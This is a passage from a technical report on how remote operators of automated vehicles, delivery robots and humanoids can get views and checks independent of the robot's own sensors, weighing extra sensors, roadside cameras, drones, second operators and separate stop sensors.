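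ISO 7856 (ISO, 2025), a standard for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles, covers the operator's video and audio fields of view. A wide field of view helps with blind spots, but the operator's view isn't independent if the robot relies on the same cameras.

### Thermal cameras, radar and sound

A different kind of sensor can help where two ordinary cameras would both fail. A thermal camera forms an image from the heat objects give off, so a child in a dark coat may stand out from a cool hedge at night. Ordinary glass blocks the infrared wavelengths most thermal cameras use, so the panes of the Chicago bus shelters would have appeared as surfaces rather than open pavement. The operator would still have had to recognise them, because glass also reflects heat from its surroundings.

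But on a summer afternoon, the pavement may be as warm as the child, who then blends into it. Thermal images also show little detail, and an operator can't use them to read a sign or reliably tell the colour of a traffic light. Mud blocks a thermal lens too, so the lens's position matters as much as an ordinary camera's.

Radar works in fog and darkness, but few operators could picture a scene from its scattered distance and speed readings. A short message, such as "solid object 2 metres ahead", would be more useful. Weast mentions that large metal plates on the road can cause radar errors, so some of these messages would be false.

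An ultrasonic sensor, which times the echo of a sound pulse, can detect clear glass a few metres away, which is far enough for a robot moving at walking pace. The reading doesn't identify the object, but an operator who sees open pavement and reads "1.5 metres" has a good reason not to approve the path.

Microphones can pick up a siren or a child's voice from behind a van, out of view of all the robot's cameras. They cannot detect a silent child, and wind and motor noise can drown out other sounds. The research vehicle in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) sends its remote driver sound through headphones and vibration through a moving seat platform, as well as video on three monitors. The driver can feel a wheel hit a kerb through the vibration, but gets no warning from it beforehand. If sound and vibration travel over the same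 network as the video, the driver loses all three when the network fails.

### Paired robots at Fukushima

A robot's forward camera is a poor guide to whether its side will clear a doorway or how far its gripper is from a valve. A second robot can show the operator both by filming the first.

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, operators sent in PackBots, small tracked robots made by iRobot, to survey radiation and read dials. *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots* (Dufek, Xiao and Murphy, 2020) reports that using a second PackBot to film the working one let the operators handle doors, valves and sensors faster.

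Two robots have separate cameras and batteries, so a dirty lens or a dead camera on one doesn't affect the other. Darkness and dust in the building still affect both, and two PackBots have the same design weaknesses. If both send their video through one radio relay, they can also lose contact at the same time.

People controlled these robots remotely, so the second view made up for the limits of the first camera rather than checking automated perception. The experience still shows how operators respond to a second view, which is relevant to robots that drive themselves. Using robots in pairs became the recognised best practice for decommissioning tasks, yet the Japanese Atomic Energy Agency told Dufek and colleagues that operators constantly try to avoid it. When each robot has its own operators, they find it hard to coordinate the view, and one person controlling both robots becomes frustrated.

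*Autonomous Visual Assistance for Robot Operations Using a Tethered UAV* (2019), by the same three researchers, adds that a remotely controlled assistant robot needs an extra operator, or even an extra crew. The extra staff may be acceptable at a damaged reactor, but not for a food delivery robot.

### Experiments on where to put the camera

Outside views can improve an operator's judgement. *Tethered Aerial Visual Assistance* (2020), also from Murphy's group, cites an experiment by another researcher, T. Murphy, on whether people could tell whether a robot was in a position to reach an object. They did better with a virtual outside camera. But designers seldom had a good basis for choosing where to put such a camera. In 25 of the 40 studies the group reviewed, researchers chose the viewpoint ad hoc.

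Dufek and colleagues tested different positions for the outside camera with 31 men who were expert operators of PackBots or of TALONs, another common bomb-disposal robot. Each man controlled a simulated robot through a web browser, which showed a large outside view and a small picture from the robot's forward camera. The outside camera could be at any of 30 points on an imaginary dome with a radius of 1.5 metres around the task. The researchers divided the points into five groups (left, right, front, back and top), and each participant did four tasks from one random point in each group, for a total of 20 rounds.

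They measured time and errors, such as collisions or falls, then grouped neighbouring viewpoints that gave similar results.

| Task | Average time, best and worst groups | Average errors, best and worst groups | Share of the dome in the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a cube without hitting its neighbours | 21.1 s and 24.6 s | 0.08 and 0.61 | 77% |
| Drive through a narrow opening | 20.5 s and 26.7 s | 0 and 1.2 | 23% |
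| Pick up a cylinder and drop it in a bin | 29.6 s and 48.8 s | 0 and 0.5 | 7% |
| Cross a ridge without falling | 23.5 s and 57.0 s | 0 and 5 | 20% |

The largest difference was for crossing the ridge, but the evidence for it is the weakest because the worst group contained only one attempt. For the cylinder, the table uses the second-worst group because nobody had tried both the best and the worst. Statistical tests that used the second-worst group for both tasks still found large differences. Results were also less predictable with poor viewpoints, as some operators coped well and others badly.

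Almost any outside camera would do for touching a cube, but the best viewpoints for picking something up covered only 7 per cent of the dome. A camera fixed to a kitchen wall would therefore have one of the best views of a humanoid picking up a wine glass only by chance. The best viewpoint also changes during a job. Dufek and colleagues point out that going through a door may need separate views for approaching it, reaching the handle, opening it and passing through.

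This study compares good outside views with bad ones. It doesn't show how much an outside view adds to the robot's own view, because every participant had both and the robot's camera always worked. No participant had to decide which of two conflicting views to believe. An experiment on shared perception failures would hide an obstacle from the onboard camera and measure how often operators notice it in the outside view.

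### Street sensors and views from other vehicles

In *ToD D1.1 Use Cases and Technical Requirements* (2021), the 5G Automotive Association, an industry group of car and telecoms companies, describes how roadside sensors could replace a vehicle's own. In its scenario, a vehicle detects that its sensors or computers have failed, stops, and sends an emergency message to a remote operator. The operator sees a virtual scene, like a video game, built from fixed roadside sensor data with real camera video added. The operator then drives the vehicle to a safe place, such as a parking spot, while watching video from a suitable roadside camera.

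With this concept, no fault in the vehicle's own lenses, cameras or calibration would affect what the operator sees. The video is essential because the virtual scene would omit anyone the roadside software misses. However, the concept doesn't help with unreported failures.

Recent trials mostly concern sending data from roadside sensors to the vehicle's software. *The End of CooL4* (Tsukada and Javanmardi, 2026) reports that a driverless bus in Kashiwa-no-ha, near Tokyo, used sensors on the traffic signals to help it turn right through a busy junction. Traffic in Japan keeps left, so a right turn crosses the oncoming lane, where a waiting lorry can hide a motorcycle. Slides from PATREC (2026), an Australian transport research centre, show that the bus carries 760-megahertz radio equipment as well as a mobile router. Japan uses that frequency for messages between roadside equipment and vehicles,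 so roadside data could still reach the bus if the mobile network failed.

Sensors above the street can detect much that a vehicle misses. *CoInfra* (2025) describes a roundabout where a light pole and signs hid a pedestrian from an automated shuttle, but raised roadside sensors detected the pedestrian. In the most demanding cases there, a score for how completely the system observed critical moments rose from 33–46 per cent with the vehicle's sensors alone to 86–100 per cent with roadside sensors added. The gain for an operator could be larger or smaller, because the score measures software detections and not what a person notices on video.

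In *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues (2026) went further and let roadside computers plan the paths of two research cars at a public junction in Braunschweig, Germany. Cameras, lidar and radar on poles covered the junction. The cars sent their positions and received planned paths in a median of 49 milliseconds, and every path message arrived. However, the team tested in favourable conditions, without sudden obstructions or deliberate communication failures.

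The Braunschweig system also shows that a separate view can still share sources of error with the robot. The poles take their time from navigation satellites, which the cars use for positioning, so jamming the satellite signal could disturb both. Small timing and calibration errors can also make one object appear twice, as they can on a single robot, so the software estimates the remaining errors from objects that both the car and the roadside sensors have detected.

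Other Japanese trials are closer to remote operation. NTT, the telecoms company, tested roadside detection of blind spots for a bus and says the bus operator judged the wireless connection good enough for remotely monitoring the vehicle's surroundings in future. This is NTT's own account, and it doesn't show that operators would catch more hazards. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began another trial of roadside equipment for automated buses in December 2025, according to Telematics Wire's *Mitsubishi tests smart vehicle infrastructure system to boost autonomous bus safety* (2025).

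A nearby vehicle could also supply the view. *RESOLVE* (2026) cites research in which vehicles share sensor data to see past obstructions. A robotaxi on the far side of a school bus might show an operator children hidden from the car that needs help. The buses in Austin already carry cameras, so the bus itself could in principle have sent Waymo's agent a picture, or just a message that its lights were on.

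Video from another car in the same company's fleet is only partly independent of the first car's sensors. The operator can judge the plain video, so an error in how the fleet's software labels objects need not mislead them. But a faulty update could freeze the cameras on both cars, and heavy rain would affect both. The operator also can't count on another car being nearby, especially on a quiet street.

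### Fixed cameras indoors

Warehouses are better suited to fixed cameras than streets are, because the company controls the building and knows where its robots go. A ceiling camera can show a worker kneeling behind a shelf. But if the robots and the camera share a Wi-Fi network or power supply, a single failure can cut off both. New shelving can also create a blind spot that nobody notices until an operator needs to see there.

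In a home, a camera on a shelf could show whether a toddler is behind the dishwasher door that blocks a humanoid's view. The camera would probably use the same router as the robot, so a router failure could cut off both views. Many people would also object to a remote worker watching their kitchen from a second angle. The company could turn the camera on only when the robot needs help and give the owner a physical lens cover, but the operator must then be able to tell a closed cover from a dark room.

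### Drones and people on site

A drone can provide a view over a parked lorry or behind a robot even where no street camera has a suitable view. The tethered drone that Murphy's group developed flies itself to a series of useful viewpoints, so one person can operate the ground robot without a second crew to fly the drone. Its software weighs the risk of flying through confined spaces against the value of the view. If the tether runs to the ground robot and carries its power, a dead battery on the robot also grounds the drone.

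Fog and darkness hide hazards from a drone's camera too, and strong wind may ground the drone when an operator needs it. A drone could also injure someone if it fell on a busy pavement. Drones therefore suit disaster sites, or perhaps a truck stranded on a closed road, better than a delivery robot that has stopped beside a scooter.

A person on site provides the view that depends least on the robot's sensors. They can walk around the bus, listen for a child and wipe the lens. In Aslam and colleagues' design, the remote operator can send someone to the vehicle. This person needs a way to stop the robot directly, because a telephone call to the operator could fail or come too late.

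People on site still struggle to see in fog and may walk into clear glass, make mistakes, or look the wrong way. The two earlier Tesla crashes in Austin showed that a safety monitor in the car doesn't guarantee that a remotely controlled car will avoid an obstacle.

The main drawback is the wait, because a delivery robot that blocks half a pavement for 20 minutes is a nuisance and may endanger a wheelchair user who has to go around it on the road. The operator could get a faster answer by asking a passenger or a customer what they see, but an untrained stranger shouldn't be the only safeguard, since a child, for example, may say "it's fine" because they want to see the robot move.

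### The cost of another picture

A second video feed can use little data if it runs only during requests. At 2 megabits per second, ten minutes of requests a day use 150 megabytes, compared with 9 gigabytes for ten hours of continuous video. However, starting the camera only when the operator needs it adds a delay, and the camera needs regular checks, like any other backup.

Coverage is a bigger problem for cameras outside the robot. 5GAA expects roadside support mainly on fixed routes such as shuttle and bus lines, where a city knows which junctions to equip, but a delivery robot may stop outside any house. In the earlier example with two kinds of scene, a separate view that was always available would cut the operator's miss rate in degraded scenes from 60 to 5 per cent. If the view were available in only half of those scenes, the miss rate would fall only to 32.5 per cent.

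Privacy law can also limit what the operator sees. To comply with European data protection rules, the Braunschweig poles process their video locally and share lists of objects, but no images. An operator who received such a list could check the robot's perception against separate sensors and software, but couldn't correct errors in the list by looking at the scene. Cities could allow live video during a request without recording it, though residents might reasonably doubt that these limits would last.

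Comparing two pictures of the same street can be difficult. A camera that faces the robot shows the robot's left side on the right of the screen, so an operator could send it around the wrong side of a scooter. If two identical robots are waiting on the pavement, the operator may look at the wrong one. The display should mark the robot that asked for help and show how old each picture is. Otherwise, when a child has just walked into one view, the operator may think the two pictures conflict, even though one is just older.

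*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that displays for remote operators typically combine a camera feed with information such as speed. An additional view competes with these for the operator's attention. This matters most for a remote driver in moving traffic, who may do better with a single alert.

Software could do some of the comparing. Wang, Karlsson and Elad M. (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, propose a roadside service that checks which objects a vehicle has reported and sends only the missing ones that might be on a collision course. They tested it in a computer emulation of a lane merge and a crossroads. Without the service, the calculated time until two vehicles would be closest repeatedly fell almost to zero. With it, the median time stayed at several seconds. In the lane merge, most of the benefit disappeared at 100 to 120 kilometres per hour when 80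 per cent of the messages were missing and the service checked only once a second.

An operator's display could use the same method to highlight a child whom the street camera has detected but the robot hasn't. The operator could then confirm the child in a moment instead of spending half a minute searching two pictures. But if the roadside software also missed the child, the highlighting would have the same drawback as other overlays.

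### Comparing the options

The table assumes that each added sensor works, has its own power and doesn't send its output through the robot's main computer. "Removed" means the cause no longer misleads both the robot and the operator, and "reduced" means the option helps in some cases. These ratings are judgements, not measured rates.

| Option | Dirty or broken main camera | Frozen main computer | Hazard hidden from the robot | Darkness | Fog | Lost mobile network | Other causes that may remain |
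|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second camera on the robot | Reduced | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains | Reduced, with a second network | Same mounting, same supplier |
| Thermal camera on the robot | Reduced | Removed | Remains | Removed | Reduced | Reduced, with a second network | Same mounting, warm background |
| Radar or ultrasound on the robot | Reduced | Reduced | Remains | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced, with a second network | Same mounting, unidentified objects |
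| Microphone on the robot | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced, with a second network | Wind, motor noise |
| Another robot or vehicle | Removed | Removed | Reduced | Remains | Remains | Remains, if both use it | Same model, same software update |
| Fixed camera | Removed | Removed | Reduced | Reduced, if it has its own light | Remains | Reduced, if wired | Same clock source, same Wi-Fi or power indoors |
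| Drone | Removed | Removed | Reduced | Remains | Remains | Remains, if both use it | Power through a tether to the robot |
| Person on site | Removed | Removed | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced, if they can stop the robot | Clear glass, inattention |

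## Reducing the dependence when sensors must be shared

A delivery robot that stops on a quiet street at night may have no second camera, no street camera nearby and nobody close enough to check. The operator then has to work from the same picture as the robot. The company can still check that picture for faults, change how the operator reaches an answer, and change what the robot does with that answer.

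### Checking the picture for faults

While a robot is moving, software can find mud on its camera lens by looking for parts of the image that stay the same while everything around them changes. Once the robot has stopped, an empty pavement doesn't change either, so the check has to run throughout the trip and keep its latest result for the operator. It will miss mud that splashes onto the lens as the robot stops, and probably a thin film that dulls the whole image evenly.

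A robot that can turn on the spot can also see past a dirty patch on its lens. If mud covers 10 degrees of the view, a turn of 15 degrees moves whatever was behind it into a clean part of the lens, and the operator may see the crouching child through the same camera. A humanoid may only need to turn its head, but a robotaxi can't turn without driving. Turning also tests for a frozen picture, because a live picture would change.

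Frame counters and time stamps are a direct test for a frozen picture. The camera gives each frame a number and a capture time. The operator's computer checks that the numbers keep rising and shows the age of the latest frame on the screen. If software on the robot repeats a frame with its old number, the computer can detect the fault within a second. But if the video encoder adds the number and time just before sending, a repeated frame gets new ones and passes the check. The age is also wrong if the robot's and operator's clocks are not synchronized.

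Comparing raw pixels can reveal a freeze that the counters miss. Electronic noise makes raw frames differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves, so if two frames are identical, one is almost certainly a repeat. The robot has to compare them before compression, which removes much of the noise.

These checks can also raise the share of perception failures that reach an operator, if the robot calls for help whenever a check fails. For failures that already reach the operator, the benefit depends on what the robot does after a warning. In the earlier example with two kinds of scene, the operator missed 60 per cent of hazards in degraded scenes, and 30.2 hazards in 10,000 got past both the robot and the operator. Suppose a check flags 80 per cent of degraded pictures and the robot then refuses any approval. If the check also flags 80 per cent of the pictures that mislead operators, 6.2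 hazards in 10,000 get past both.

That assumption is optimistic, because the pictures that mislead people often look normal, and software may pass them for the same reason. If the check flags only 40 of every 60 misleading pictures, 10.2 hazards in 10,000 get past. So the company should test the check on pictures that have misled operators as well as on obviously dirty ones.

### Comparing sensors and warning the operator

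A comparison between sensors can reveal a fault that isn't visible in either sensor's data alone. Antonante and colleagues use such comparisons as tests in a "diagnostic graph", which links each test to the parts of the perception system whose faults could explain the result. One of their methods looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the results. In simulations with Baidu's Apollo driving software, their fault monitors typically ran in less than 5 milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, detected faults early enough to stop the vehicle before an accident.

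Looking for the smallest set of faults makes sense when faults are rare and unrelated. It is less suitable when faults have a common cause, such as fog that degrades both the camera and the lidar. Comparing the sensors reveals no fault if both miss the same object, as can happen with clear glass.

Voting has a similar weakness. Aslam and colleagues run several different AI models at once and exclude any model whose output differs too much from the others. This protects against a mistake by one model, but if all the models rely on the same muddy image, most may agree that the path is empty and outvote the one that detected the child.

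When two sensors disagree, the operator needs to know where. A marker that reads "lidar detects something here" is more useful than a general fault symbol, but too many false warnings would make it less useful. Alberdi and colleagues describe how a correct prompt on a mammogram can lose its value for a radiologist when obviously false prompts surround it.

When a lens is dirty, the display could shade the affected area and disable the approval button if the robot's path crosses that area. The operator then doesn't have to remember what a warning symbol means or decide how seriously to take it. If the check for dirt gives many false alarms, though, operators will want a way to override it, and they may get into the habit of doing so.

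### What standards and remote-driving rules require

ISO 16505 (ISO, 2019), which sets minimum requirements for cameras and monitors that replace a vehicle's mirrors, covers some of these faults. It treats these systems as safety-relevant and has separate clauses on delay, failure behaviour, overlays and the influence of weather. Where possible, it bases its requirements on what a good conventional mirror shows. But a screen that is good enough to replace a mirror may not be good enough for a remote driver, who can't look out of the window when in doubt about the screen.

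UN Regulation No. 46, an international rule on mirrors and their replacements, is stricter on some points. According to the testing company TÜV Rheinland, it requires a contrast of at least 10:1 at night, against 5:1 in the ISO standard, and limits the brightness of smears from strong lights. Both requirements would help a remote operator make out a dark coat near a street lamp. An amendment on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, gives devices for indirect vision at most 200 milliseconds to scan and display the scene.

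Germany's transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) set rules specifically for remote driving in its *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance in force from December 2025 to November 2030. It normally allows a total of 0.2 seconds for the picture to reach the driver and the driver's command to reach the vehicle. The driver's display must show the current delay. If the delay exceeds the limit, the system calculates a lower speed so that the car travels no farther during the delay than it did at 0.2 seconds. For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour must slow to 40 if the delay rises to 0.25 seconds.

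The delay display could reveal that the picture has frozen. The ordinance defines the delay as the time from capture until the screen shows the complete image. If the time stamps come from the camera, the displayed delay keeps rising while a frame is frozen, but if the company only measures how long data takes to cross the network, the display shows a normal delay beside an old picture.

Several other requirements in the ordinance would help with shared failures:

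- The company must test the cameras every day before the vehicle starts work.
- If a component fails or delivers less data, the vehicle must inform the driver at once or bring itself to a safe stop.
- The screen must let the driver clearly identify moving and stationary objects at a suitable distance, even in darkness and poor visibility.
- Drivers must learn about possible errors in the video during their training.

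But the ordinance contains no specific test for a frozen picture or a dirty lens, and a morning check won't find mud that lands on the lens later. The vehicle must keep data from ten seconds before an accident or near miss to ten seconds after it. The required data include the network delay and the commands sent to the vehicle, but not the driver's video, so investigators may know what the driver did without knowing what the driver saw. The ordinance covers only remote driving, so it sets no requirements for an operator who just advises an automated vehicle.

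### Judging the video before seeing the overlays

Picture checks don't help when the picture is sound but a label is wrong. The mammography experiments suggested that wrong or missing prompts may mislead people, so the company could show the operator plain video first and record whether they think the path is clear before adding the boxes.

The company also has to decide whether operators may change their minds after seeing the boxes. Alberdi and colleagues explain that in the mammography procedure, a reader who had decided to recall a patient before seeing the prompts was not supposed to withdraw that decision afterwards. A robot company could adopt the same rule and let operators change "go" to "stop" after seeing the boxes, but not "stop" to "go".

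Researchers often measure how much people rely on a machine by asking for their answer before and after they see its advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw predictions and explanations from one or more AI systems before making a final decision. The difference between the two answers shows how much the advice influenced them. A robot company that recorded operators' answers before and after they saw its overlays could find out how often the overlays change an operator's mind, and whether the change is usually for the better.

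Asking people to make their own judgment before seeing an AI tool's answer can reduce their dependence on it, but has some drawbacks. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the tool's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. To the researchers' surprise, the extra step didn't increase the time spent on the task. But these radiologists were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool.

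Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a similar step in 2021, along with two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Operators who dislike a procedure may enter the first answer without really looking.

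*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found a related trade-off in fact-checking. Dividing the work into visible steps made people more critical of AI advice and reduced over-reliance to some extent. It also made them less confident and less willing to accept the final advice, so they might reject correct advice. An additional task, annotating the supporting documents, may have demanded too much concentration.

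As with overlays in general, whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the operator's role. Judging first suits an operator who approves paths for a robot that always stops for whatever it detects better than one who drives in traffic and has no time to answer twice.

The procedure can also fail in ways that are hard to see from the answers. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the extra step may put people under time pressure, so they search less thoroughly. An operator who knows the boxes are coming may also record "clear" for a dark shape by the hedge, expecting a box to appear if the shape matters.

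The radiologists added the step without spending more time, but robot operators may not be able to. If a request normally takes 20 seconds and the first look adds five, the company needs a quarter more operator time to handle the same number of requests. It could limit the extra time by using the step only for requests that would set the robot moving.

### Asking the operator to mark what is clear

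Even with the boxes hidden, the robot's question can still direct the operator's attention. An open question requires the operator to describe the scene instead of confirming one detail. It also avoids combining two questions, which the Austin prompt did. However, a free description takes time to write, and the robot may misinterpret it.

The operator could instead draw on the display the area of pavement that they can see is clear. The robot would proceed only if its whole path, with a margin on each side, lay inside that area. To draw it, the operator has to look along the path, not just at the scooter, and leave out anything hidden by mud. An operator in a hurry may still learn to draw the same shape every time. Drawing also doesn't help with a frozen picture in which the pavement looks clear.

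### Using two operators

A company can send the same request to two operators who don't see each other's answers, and keep the robot where it is unless both approve. This works well against lapses of attention, but not against hazards that neither operator can see.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators judge 100 hazards that the robot has missed. Mud or clear glass hides eight of them from everyone, and each operator also misses 2 per cent of the other 92 through inattention. On average, one operator misses about 9.8 hazards, and two operators both miss about 8.0. Multiplying the two operators' miss rates would give an estimate of only about one hazard missed by both.

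People may also make less effort when they share a task. Alberdi and colleagues mention "social loafing", in which shared work dilutes responsibility. An operator who knows that someone else will check the same path may look at it less carefully, even without seeing the other person's answer. Unnecessary refusals also become more common. If each operator wrongly refuses 5 per cent of clear paths, the robot will wait unnecessarily at nearly 10 per cent of them. The extra staff time is easier to justify for rare, high-risk requests, such as passing a school bus, than for routine ones, such as passing a parked scooter.

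### Mixing in known test cases

Airport security software regularly adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. A robot company could similarly add recorded requests with known hazards to its operators' queue. No live robot would be waiting for the answer, so a mistake would have no consequences on the street.

Test cases give operators practice in finding hazards that have no box around them. They can also show that operators have started missing more hazards after a change to the software or the overlays. If one request in 50 is a test, an operator who handles 100 requests a day gets two tests a day. It takes 59 test cases without a miss to support a conditional miss rate below 5 per cent, so that operator would need about 30 working days. A team of 30 could complete 59 cases in a day, but the result would describe the team as a whole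 and not each operator.

Operators may learn to recognise old clips, and the company can include only hazards it knows about. Practice can't help anyone see a child behind a blob of mud. The tests should still include such scenes, with "I can't tell" as the correct answer, because operators need practice in refusing as well as finding hazards.

### Full authority to stop, limited authority to proceed

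An unnecessary stop usually delays the work, but a wrong approval can injure someone. An operator can therefore have full authority to stop a robot but only limited authority to let it continue.

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr requires emergency switches for both the remote driver and any passengers. After the vehicle has stopped itself safely, remote driving may resume only once someone has identified the cause and dealt with it, even if the driver thinks the road looks clear. According to the industrial networking company HMS Networks, the EU's machinery regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information about the machine remotely.

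A wireless emergency stop gives the operator another way to send a command, but doesn't improve what the operator sees. It is of little use when the robot hasn't called the operator, because nobody is watching. Stopping is also dangerous in some places, such as a level crossing, so the command may have to send the vehicle to a safer place nearby instead of stopping it immediately.

Under a stricter rule, the robot would accept an operator's permission to proceed only if evidence from a source other than the shared camera supported it. That evidence could be an ultrasonic reading of free space ahead for a path around a scooter, or a radio message from the signal for a traffic light. A second operator watching the same video would not count, nor would a 3D graphic that shows no obstacles but is drawn from that video. The evidence would also have to concern the specific hazard, since an ultrasonic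 sensor can't detect whether a light is red.

The rule fails if the other source has the same blind spot. It also leaves robots waiting when no other evidence exists. If that happened in 20 per cent of requests, a fleet with 1,000 requests a day would have 200 a day that needed another solution, such as a different route or a visit from a technician. Managers would feel pressure to accept weaker evidence, so the company should write down in advance what evidence it will accept.

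### An onboard stop from a separate ranging sensor

A simple ranging sensor, such as ultrasound, radar or a laser, can stop the robot regardless of what its perception system has detected or what the operator believes. The sensor should signal the motor controller directly, so that a crash of the main computer can't block the stop. Unlike the measures that improve the operator's judgement, it also works when the robot hasn't called an operator.

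The sensor needs enough range for the robot's speed. A delivery robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows by 2 metres per second every second stops in about 0.9 metres, which an ultrasonic sensor can cover. A car at 20 miles per hour takes about 10 metres to stop, so it generally needs radar or lidar.

Aslam and colleagues' design includes a backup that uses fixed geometric rules instead of AI. It groups lidar points into clusters and tries to fit simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This helps with objects that weren't in the AI models' training data. But a crouching child may not match the size limits for a pedestrian, and a lidar fault can affect the backup as well as any AI models that use the same lidar. A sensor that stops the robot for any object within a metre doesn't depend on size limits, although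 it will also stop the robot for tall grass and carrier bags.

German rules require remotely driven vehicles to have emergency braking that is functionally distinct from the system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. They don't explicitly require the emergency braking to use a different sensor from the driver's video, so a vehicle could comply even if both depend on one camera.

A ranging sensor can also miss hazards. A thick winter coat may absorb ultrasound, and an angled pane of glass may reflect the pulse away from the sensor. A beam aimed straight ahead won't detect the edge of a trench, or a child who is still off to one side. The sensor can't recognise signal lights either. A humanoid's hand can't stop for every nearby object, because it has to approach the wine glass it is picking up, so limiting the force of the arm would make more sense there.

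The benefit can still be large. In the earlier example of reported and unreported failures, 28 per cent of perception failures went uncorrected. If the ranging sensor misses 30 per cent of those, the uncorrected share falls to 0.28 × 0.3, or 8.4 per cent. The operator's conditional miss rate is still 10 per cent, because the sensor adds a check without making the operator any more independent of the robot's perception.

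The company must measure the sensor's 30 per cent miss rate on failures that both the robot and the operator missed, because all three may miss clear glass. If the robot already uses the sensor to reject an operator's wrong answers, the company must count the sensor's effect in either the rejection rate or the final multiplication, but not both.

### How much credit each measure justifies

These are judgements about what a company could claim in a safety case, and the company would still need to test the conditional miss rate before claiming any more credit for the operator.

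| Measure | Dependence it reduces | More credit for the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked-lens and frozen-picture checks | Shared camera faults that the operator can't notice | Yes, for the faults detected, if the robot then refuses approval |
| Comparison between sensors | Reliance on one sensor or software module | Only if the operator sees where the sensors disagree |
| Plain video before overlays | Influence of boxes and labels | Yes, if operators follow the procedure under normal time pressure |
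| Open question or drawn area | Influence of the robot's question | Yes, for visible hazards outside the robot's question |
| Second operator | Reliance on one person's attention | Some for lapses, none for hidden hazards |
| Known test cases | Unnoticed changes in how operators respond to the robot's output | No, but the results can support existing credit |
| Other evidence before proceeding | Reliance on the operator's view of the shared picture | No, the credit belongs to the other source |
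| Separate ranging sensor | Reliance on both perception and the operator | No, the sensor is a separate layer |
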